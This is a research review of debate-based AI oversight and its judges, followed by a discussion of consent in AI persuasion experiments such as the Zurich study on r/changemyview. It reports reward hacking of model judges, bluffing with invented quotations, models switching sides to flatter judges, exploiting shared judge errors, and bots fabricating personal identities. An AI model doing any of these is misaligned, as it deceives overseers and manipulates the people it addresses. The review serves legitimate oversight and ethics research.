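An opponent is most useful against an advocate who is hiding a lack of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues argue that an unsupported assertion looks weaker beside a case with quotations, even if neither side mentions the contrast. Their consultants could repeat themselves without looking weak because the judge had no opposing case to compare. An opponent helps in this way only if one side has better evidence and the judge can recognise it.

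Letting the judge compare solutions is not enough to prevent hacking. In a preliminary test, the DeepMind researchers showed the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one the judge preferred. Alice learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This seems to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues' result, but their two advocates defended different answers, while Alice's two solutions could share an answer and the same tricks, and neither contained criticism of the other.

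The judge also has to check what the opponent says, as Elasky and colleagues found when they compared judges in debates without training. DeepMind tested a version of this by switching off its judge's private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so the judge could hardly work through a problem itself. Bob then relied mainly on bluffing, including made-up quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge.

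Giving Alice a chance to reply raised her accuracy considerably, nearly to what she had achieved with the normal judge and no reply. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics. Her replies copied Bob's bold text, capital letters and accusations, but in this case the added correction outweighed the added rhetoric. A reply added nothing with the normal judge, which could check the mathematics for itself.

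It is unclear whether the critic should learn alongside the advocate. In DeepMind's early trials, training the advocate against a frozen critic did no better than training the advocate alone, so the researchers concluded that the critic had to learn too. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the best. In those experiments, rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. A frozen critic can't learn to exploit the judge, so it would be the safer choice if it worked equally well.

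Warning judges about an advocate's aims may also protect them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some of their participants that they were talking to an AI, which made no difference, perhaps because almost everyone had already realised it. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. The judge in a debate usually knows from the start that each side wants to win, so debate may already provide some of this protection. But the participants may have just discounted everything the chatbot said. The experiment used policy questions with no correct answer, so it can't show whether the warning made people better at separating good arguments from bad ones.

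A final DeepMind experiment suggests why an honest opponent can still lose. The researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for saying whether her solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

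## Choosing the judges

The honest critic in DeepMind's last experiment could hardly change its judge's mind, and might have done better with a different judge. Even among judges who reason perfectly, the choice of judge affects how an argument scores. Suppose a piece of evidence about an AI system is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Three judges accept that figure, but their prior probabilities that the system is dangerous are 5%, 50% and 95%. Each will block the system's release if their credence in danger is above some threshold.

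| Prior | Posterior | Change, in points | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | +12 | Now blocks | Still releases | Still releases |
| 50% | 80% | +30 | Would have blocked anyway | Now blocks | Still releases |
| 95% | 99% | +4 | Would have blocked anyway | Would have blocked anyway | Would have blocked anyway |

The threshold for blocking a system depends on how bad the judge thinks each mistake would be. A judge who thinks releasing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one should block when the probability of danger is above 10%, while a judge with the opposite priorities should block only when it is above 90%. The argument changes only the sceptic's decision at the lowest threshold, only the undecided judge's at the middle one, and nobody's at the highest.

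An equally strong argument that the system is safe would lower the 95% judge's estimate by 12 points and the 5% judge's by only 4. A panel of 5% judges would therefore score the alarming argument about three times as high as the reassuring one.

Real judges also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Those who already know an argument, like the experts at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event, may not change their minds at all.

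A judge's ability can also change which format works best. A reply from Alice helped only DeepMind's weakened judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the weakened judge's verdicts with a reply got worse during training about as slowly as the normal judge's did without one, but they started from a lower point.

### The same texts before another audience

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, randomly selected from authors at three leading conferences, to rate eight texts and talks introducing AI safety. The researchers scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

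A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked second to last, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. Yet both are popular among effective altruists, whose movement supports much of the work on AI risk, and Beckstead broadly accepted Carlsmith's argument when he ran the Future Fund's prize. Some of the researchers' comments help explain the difference. They wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk.

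The comparison between audiences is only suggestive, because the survey was a small pilot and Gates and Burns knew effective altruists' preferences only from anecdotes. The three ratings also didn't measure whether anyone's mind had changed. A reader noted that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, so something on a different subject could have won. Another reader's guess, which nobody has tested, was that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before, but would learn the basic arguments for catastrophe from the talk that ranked second.

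Gates gave that second-ranked talk. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey, and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this made much difference, because the participants seemed happy to write critical comments. Another reader suspected that researchers call an argument "speculative" when its author has low status in their field, and suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but didn't expect to have the resources for that experiment.

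### Mainstream and sceptical judges

The choice of judges can also determine whether one protocol appears to beat another. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, mainstream and sceptical participants judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the advocate. The table shows how often they were right before and after these sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Final lead for debate, in points |
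|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% | 10.1 |

Debate helped both sceptical and mainstream judges by about 7 points, but consultancy helped the sceptics and harmed the mainstream judges. Debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance, so the researchers would have had no clear evidence that debate was better if they had used only sceptics. If they had used only mainstream judges, they would have overestimated debate's advantage for the whole group.

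The mainstream judges were especially vulnerable to a lone advocate that was wrong. When it argued against their correct answer, only 39.5% kept that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges may have given more weight to an AI system citing scientific sources. The sceptics sometimes resisted the advocate even when it agreed with them. When it supported a judge's wrong answer, 28% of sceptics switched to the right one, compared with 9% of mainstream judges. These last two figures each come from fewer than 50 sessions.

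The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, even though one accepted the scientific consensus and the other doubted it. Someone who correctly believes that masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. So judges whose general outlook seems right won't necessarily judge specific claims well.

The judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies, with an average squared error of 0.231 compared with 0.335. Always reporting 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancies was less accurate than an uninformative guess.

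### Advocates who learn what the judge believes

An advocate who knows the judge's views may change sides to match them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with four language models and questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the 300 questions and kept the 145 that every model still answered consistently.

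Before a debate or consultancy, the researchers told each model about a judge likely to disagree with it and asked which side it preferred to argue. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would be told about a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the answer the judge would presumably like, but they seldom switched without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would argue alone, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they would face an opponent.

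The experiment didn't show whether this flattery would have worked, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the person described. With this judge, the models were more persuasive when arguing for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

However, the judge may already have agreed with the advocates. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it made the same choice in 84.5% of repeated judgements on a question, regardless of which models were arguing. Models trained on similar data probably have similar moral views, so an advocate defending its own belief would often have been defending the judge's belief too.

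Other results depended on the judge. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it usually preferred those that models had made against their own beliefs, and rated them clearer and more relevant. When the advocates took turns, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker, while Liu and colleagues' human judges seemed to favour the first.

### Correcting a false belief

In the October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues turned from the advocates' beliefs to the judges'. They chose ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the judges started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is more likely to believe that the United States only funded research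 into them in the 1970s than that it banned supersonic passenger flights.

Each of the 507 human participants took part in one of five versions of the experiment. In the basic debate, the judge chose a statement, read three short turns from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters were not told what the judge believed.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy did not help. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so debate's advantage looks larger when measured by gains than by final scores, which differ by about nine points. In another version, the researchers tested judges on a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The judges might have corrected their broader belief, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

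Judges were more often right when they were more confident after a debate. Across the debate and group-discussion versions, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard the less confident judgements, but would then have no judgement on many questions.

When the judges were models, the researchers created the prior by instructing the model to hold a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4's judgments follow the assigned belief slightly more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Debate worked better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its accuracy with a false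 belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

These instructions imitate belief imperfectly. They told the model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that stayed wrong may just have been following the first instruction. When no belief was assigned, GPT-5.2 was the only one of five commercial models to improve clearly. Three small open models all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

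### Why more judges can help

One remedy for a bad judge is to use several. The standard theory goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 showed that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

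With seven judges, at least four must be right:

35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ = 0.710.

The majority does better because when one judge is wrong, the others are often right. That can't happen when they all make the same mistake. Suppose all the judges give the same answer on some share of questions, still with a 60% chance of being right, and vote independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two judges' errors.

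| Share of questions on which judges vote as one | Three judges right | Seven judges right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 62.4% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Judges who read the same debate share a source of error, since they all see the same misleading evidence. They may also share biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases can lead human evaluators to make systematic errors when they check the work of more capable AI systems.

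Adding judges can make the verdict less accurate. If an advocate finds a technique that reduces each judge's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three independent judges will be right 35% of the time, and a majority of seven 29%.

Shared errors also change what a unanimous vote means. *When Consensus Acquits* criticises the standard theory for assuming that judges are independent, an assumption under which each additional vote to convict strengthens the evidence of guilt. It contrasts that theory with the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

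An example shows how such a rule could make sense. Seven judges, each right 60% of the time, consider a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. If they err independently, a 7–0 vote for the claim makes it 94% likely to be true. Suppose, though, that in one case out of ten an advocate uses a trick that makes all seven accept the claim whether or not it is true. A 7–0 vote then makes the claim only 55% likely, because the trick may well have produced the result. A 6–1 vote makes it 88% likely, because the trick would have persuaded all seven judges and so can't have been used.

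### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues found that human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after.

Most of that improvement came from the debate. The votes were calculated by reanalysing judgements in which individuals had been right 61.3% of the time, so simple voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time, which is more than the vote achieved. Weighting by confidence probably helped because the more confident judges were more accurate. It could reduce accuracy on a subject where the people who are wrong are the most certain.

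Discussing the debate did not clearly make judges more accurate. In one version, groups of two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. In another, each person discussed it with two language models, one assigned to each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

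### Juries of models

Panels of models gained much less from voting. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after. Seven copies were not clearly better than three. The figures are low partly because the researchers gave the false belief to a majority of the judges in half the panels, so panels that never changed their minds would have been right about half the time.

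When the copies discussed the case, they tended to conform. A judge outnumbered two to one changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, outnumbered judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time. This was particularly harmful where the majority had started with the true belief, as those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

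Outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often (25.8%) than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs (17.7%). In seven-judge panels that drew on five different models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% giving up a right answer and 27.8% correcting a wrong one. Discussion raised those mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity therefore looks promising, but the researchers also gave those panels' members different demographic identities, so it's unclear which kind of diversity helped. They did not test voting without discussion in mixed panels.

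Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of all the possible three-judge juries drawn from the five best judges, the most accurate was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges with 89% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 97%.

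The judges must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes. Some of these may have been faults in the automatic marking, which would count against every judge. The task was also easier than judging a debate, because the judges had the correct answer and only had to compare it with the solution. Even so, letting them debate one another lowered their accuracy in every arrangement Laddha and colleagues tried.

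Model judges may also err in the same direction. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, wrongly accepting a solution accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats. The weakest judge, however, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions about equally often. Taking a majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If three judges each independently approve 60% of wrong solutions, a majority will approve about 65% of them.

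### Errors an advocate can look for

Adding judges protects least against an advocate who searches for mistakes they share. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows how judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a defence and predict that enlarging a jury won't help if its members share the same bias. The results from the panels of Claude copies fit that prediction. But the advocates in Carro and colleagues' experiment defended statements chosen in advance, so they couldn't look for a claim that would fool the whole jury.

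The judge in the earlier example has only one mistaken belief, that 91 is prime, and it lets Alice win with a false count of the primes up to 100. Adding six more judges with the same belief would not change the result.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers on a small, fixed share of questions. With a share of 1%, Bob could correct the answer about 91 and defeat Alice's false count. But he could also change a correct answer, so an honest Alice could no longer defend the exact count of 25. She could still defend the claim that there are fewer than 30 primes, because changing one answer wouldn't make it false. In general, if both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds despite any errors within the allowed share.

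It is hard to decide which questions to measure that share over. A judge who is wrong only about 91, out of the numbers from 1 to 100, has a 1% error rate on those numbers but will be wrong every time if every debate ends at 91. Skilled debaters might bring judges strange questions that people rarely encounter, so a low error rate on ordinary questions could be very misleading.

A reader asked how anyone could set the share without knowing the correct answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers to check against. Otherwise, developers could increase the share until the system stopped making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. The second method gives developers a workable setting but doesn't measure how often their judges are wrong.

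### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used weaker language models in place of people when they compared debate with other protocols. A good substitute should be persuaded by the same arguments as a person, which even an accurate judge might not be.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this against decisions people had really made. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers told eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

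The models disagreed with the posters on 41% to 46% of replies, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 came closest to the human decisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so a verdict shared by several models could still be a poor guide to how people would react.

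Models with similar error rates could make very different errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 33%. A researcher would conclude that most arguments work or that most don't, depending on which model they used as the judge.

The wording of the task mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked the models, as outside observers, to predict the poster's reaction, all eight became harder to persuade, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 80% to about 20%.

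People and models both tended to favour longer replies and ones with links. But people responded better to replies that brought in new material and used confident language, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the words of the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though these made up only 1% of the sample. An advocate trained against a model judge might therefore learn habits that don't work on people and miss some of the ones that persuade them.

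People would probably also find it hard to predict a stranger's reaction from one post, so low agreement isn't necessarily specific to models. The records are also imperfect, because a reply without a delta may have changed the poster's mind later in the conversation, and a delta can mark anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. But agreement this low is a strong reason to test any proposed model judge against human decisions before using it to measure persuasion.

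Giving a model a persona can make it a more accurate judge without making it judge more like a person. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the backgrounds and COVID beliefs of different people. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without a persona. A developer who only wants correct verdicts should welcome the 8-point difference from human judges, but a researcher who wants to know how people would respond should worry about it.

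Models are not always more accurate judges than people. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the answers depended on a story that neither kind of judge could read, people outperformed models in every protocol. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models started far ahead of the people and had probably seen many of the facts during training.

### Who appoints the judge

Carro and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a saying among trial lawyers: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." American courts therefore involve both sides in the choice. In a procedure called *voir dire*, lawyers question prospective jurors about beliefs and experiences that might prevent them from judging the case fairly. Professional jury consultants predict jurors' leanings, and *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compares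 them with machine-learning models at this task.

If an advocate could choose the judge, the choice would depend on the scoring rule. With the three judges from the first table and a threshold of 50%, an advocate scored on belief change would want the undecided judge, who moves 30 points, while one scored on winning a favourable verdict would want the judge who already believes the claim. The organiser can prevent such choices by describing the pool of eligible judges in advance and drawing from it at random. Reporting the results separately for each kind of judge, as Rahman and colleagues did, would also show whether the outcome depended on the mix of judges.

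### Whether advocates know the judge's prior

Telling advocates what the judge believes helps them answer the judge's real doubts, which is why Oliver Habryka wanted to know the Future Fund's cruxes. It also lets them aim at a threshold or flatter the judge, as the models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment tried to do. Open Philanthropy compromised by publishing the range of its judges' credences and keeping their names secret.

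Another option is for each judge to give their prior to a third party, who publishes it only after the verdict. Advocates couldn't tailor their arguments to it, and the judge couldn't later misreport it to appear more or less open-minded. The judge could still publish the reasons behind the prior, so advocates would know which objections to address.

Keeping a judge's prior secret works only if advocates can't find it out in other ways. In October 2025, a federal judge in California imposed a sanction over research into jurors that a LinkedIn notification had revealed. Mondaq's *When Jury Duty Means Surrendering Your Digital Life* warns that lawyers can now use AI tools to build detailed psychological profiles of prospective jurors. Someone who has written publicly about AI risk for years would be even easier to profile. If the judge is a publicly available model, no one can keep its prior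 secret, since an advocate can ask it the question thousands of times and test every argument on it beforehand.

### Whether the judge has an interest in the answer

An interest in the answer gives a judge a reason to misreport a change of mind, while a strong prior alone does not. The Future Fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters partly because it was judging criticisms of beliefs on which it had already spent tens of millions of dollars. An AI company that appoints the judge of its own safety case has a similar conflict, because the verdict determines whether it can release a product.

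Paying judges for accuracy is a weak defence against misreporting. Suppose a judge earns $100 minus $100 times the squared error of their final credence, a proper scoring rule. If their true credence is 0.40, reporting 0.30 lowers their expected payment by $1. A judge who stands to gain more than $1 from the lower number would do better to report it. On a question like the Future Fund's, the payment might never come due.

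A model judge can be biased when it evaluates a copy of itself. Carro and colleagues' 2025 paper cites earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different model family, although SLMJURY's results suggest that different families may still share many errors.

Excluding judges who have a stake in the outcome often means giving up expertise, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it or have publicly defended a position on its risks. Courts deal with this by letting experts testify and leaving the verdict to people with no stake in the case. A contest about AI risk could do the same, with experts answering the judges' factual questions in writing and disclosing their interests. When the experts disagreed, the judges would still have to decide whom to believe, which is hard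 without knowing the subject.

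## What judges consent to

Jurors know whom each lawyer represents, that the lawyers will try to persuade them, and that the other side will reply. People who judge arguments in persuasion research often know much less. They may have agreed to hear arguments without agreeing to hear false ones, be deceived about who is speaking, let an advocate use their personal information, or keep whatever belief the argument leaves them with. Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the others. Someone who asks a friend to argue against their views on immigration hasn't given the friend permission to invent statistics or search their messages for weak points.

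### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could persuade people on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where users award a delta to replies that change their view. These users had agreed to hear arguments, but the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content and bots. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers describe the procedure:

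1. A model selected new posts that someone could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. Community-style replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned a delta.
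3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model judge picked one in a knockout tournament.
4. An account that looked like an ordinary user's posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

A researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but many of the comments that passed claimed personal identities that a language model can't have. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments that claimed to be from a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity such as an occupation, an ethnicity or a past experience.

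Users did not know that they were in an experiment, that a model had written the replies or that another model might have profiled them. The moderators and Reddit didn't know either. The profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so ethics and privacy were not a concern.

The draft reports how often each kind of reply earned a delta.

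| Reply | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by people | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These figures come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers replied to, because they excluded every post that somebody later deleted. Losing more than half the sample could have biased the rates, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and the three groups were about the same size, the models' overall rate would still have been about 6.6%. The human figure covers all direct replies, including careless ones, so the researchers also compared the models with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The generic and personalised replies did better than about 99% of these users.

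The reported delta rates don't separate users who changed their minds because of a sound argument from those who did so because of fabricated evidence, such as an invented survivor's testimony. Personalised replies beat generic ones by only about one point, which could easily be chance. To personalise them, the researchers had inferred people's ethnicity and politics without permission, for no clear gain.

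### The complaint and the university's response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and informed users on 26 April in a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They wanted the university to advise against publication, review how it had approved the study, apologise publicly and require moderators' permission for any future experiment that interacted with users. They also alleged that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

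The commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. But it had no legal power to prevent publication, and the university thought the insights were important and the risks minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

The researchers gave up on publication soon after the moderators' post. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university then said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also said that its ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging".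 The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow it. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) adds that they later apologised.

### The researchers' defence

Before withdrawing the paper, the researchers defended the experiment in a reply to the moderators, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They believed its benefits "substantially outweigh its risks" because malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections or incite hatred. They had chosen a forum where people ask for opposing arguments, and said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In their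 draft, they also argued that earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew researchers were watching them.

That last argument has some force, because a forum user who awards a delta has no reason to please an experimenter and is the person whose opinion is at stake. But the value of the knowledge doesn't explain why these users had to supply it without being asked. Nor can their invitation to argue reasonably be taken as consent to invented testimony about rape.

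Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators also thought it was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That comparison is only partly fair, because raters can judge which replies to archived posts look persuasive, but the original posters never see the replies and so can't change their minds.

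One reader of the Retraction Watch report suggested a compromise based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. If people can't approve a particular secret without spoiling it, they can still approve that kind of secret in general. The researchers could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The reader expected most members to refuse, but argued that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason not to ask.

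Offline tests raise a smaller question of consent, since people who post on a forum haven't specifically agreed to become research material. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper because the paper had distressed the community it studied. The Future Fund's prize didn't raise this problem, because the judge had invited persuasion.

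### What disclosure does to the result

Telling judges the purpose of an experiment can make them more eager to please the researchers or, as with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, harder to persuade.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied resistance to persuasion in 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, argued for the consensus among economists. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. These participants also wrote more and argued back more.

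The warning was about political bias, so a plain statement of an experiment's purpose might have a different effect. But the warning made people harder to persuade when the advocate was trying to correct a mistake, and this resistance did not make them more accurate.

Some disclosures seem to affect the measurement much less. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which a model reduced false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to an AI. If this also holds for other topics, researchers can often tell participants which one they are talking to without spoiling the measurement. In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders, however, everyone gave informed consent, but Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to tell the people being persuaded whether their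 partner was human.

### Consent without full disclosure

Researchers can preserve the measurement by delaying part of the disclosure. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to the study's procedures and then talked with a model that had a hidden incentive. They had not agreed to this particular deception, but at the end the researchers revealed the incentive and explained that they were studying covert influence.

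Participants can also consent in general terms. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They didn't know the assistant would argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers asked participants who already used another AI system to have it summarize their preferences for the new assistant. Personal information therefore came from the participants, whereas the Zurich researchers had taken it from users' posting histories.

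This experiment provided evidence from everyday AI use, which the Zurich researchers had said was missing, and its participants had agreed to take part. It wasn't a perfect substitute for a secret experiment, because knowing they might encounter persuasion may have made participants warier. They also seem to have noticed the persuasion, since they rated the assistant 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them than a control group did. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it.

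Consent is harder to obtain when researchers want to study an existing community. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) disclosed only in the account profiles that its accounts were research bots, because the researchers thought climate sceptics would distrust scientists. The paper acknowledges that some members may not have realised that research was taking place.

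*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) involved even less disclosure. Automated accounts, some of them posing as human, gave awards to Reddit users who had not consented. The researchers planned to inform these users through a single public post rather than individually, because they were unlikely to remember the award. That seems proportionate for an award, but it would be a poor way to inform someone who had changed their mind about a serious question, since they might never see the post.

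### Whether debriefing undoes a changed belief

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what they did, but people can keep a belief even after the evidence for it is discredited. The psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed this in a classic study, *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). They asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how beliefs can outlast their evidence, generally removed the false impression.

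That experiment concerned people's beliefs about their own abilities. Beliefs about the world may be harder to correct, because a judge who learns that an advocate had a hidden motive still doesn't know which of its claims were false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants agreed to join a study where some information might be inaccurate. Those who talked with a model that argued for a conspiracy theory had to complete a structured corrective debriefing before they left. A specific correction like this is more promising than a general apology, because the effect of Costello and colleagues' tailored counterarguments lasted well.

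Researchers shouldn't assume that a change of opinion will fade without correction. Before their main experiment, the researchers in the universal basic income study had some participants discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. Three weeks later, about 60% of the effect on their opinions remained.

The r/changemyview users depended mostly on the moderators for a debriefing. The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and left the accounts' comments up so people could read them in context. This could undo the effect of invented testimony, since a user who had trusted a supposed trauma counsellor now knew the counsellor didn't exist. But a user who had accepted an argument about teachers' pay would still have to work out whether it was sound.

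### Simulated judges and official rules

Some manipulation tests would be hard to justify even with a careful debriefing. One of the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared has a model play a con artist who talks someone into donating money. They used simulated people because automated methods can cover high-risk persuasion that would be difficult or unethical to test on real people. But simulated judges are often poor substitutes for people.

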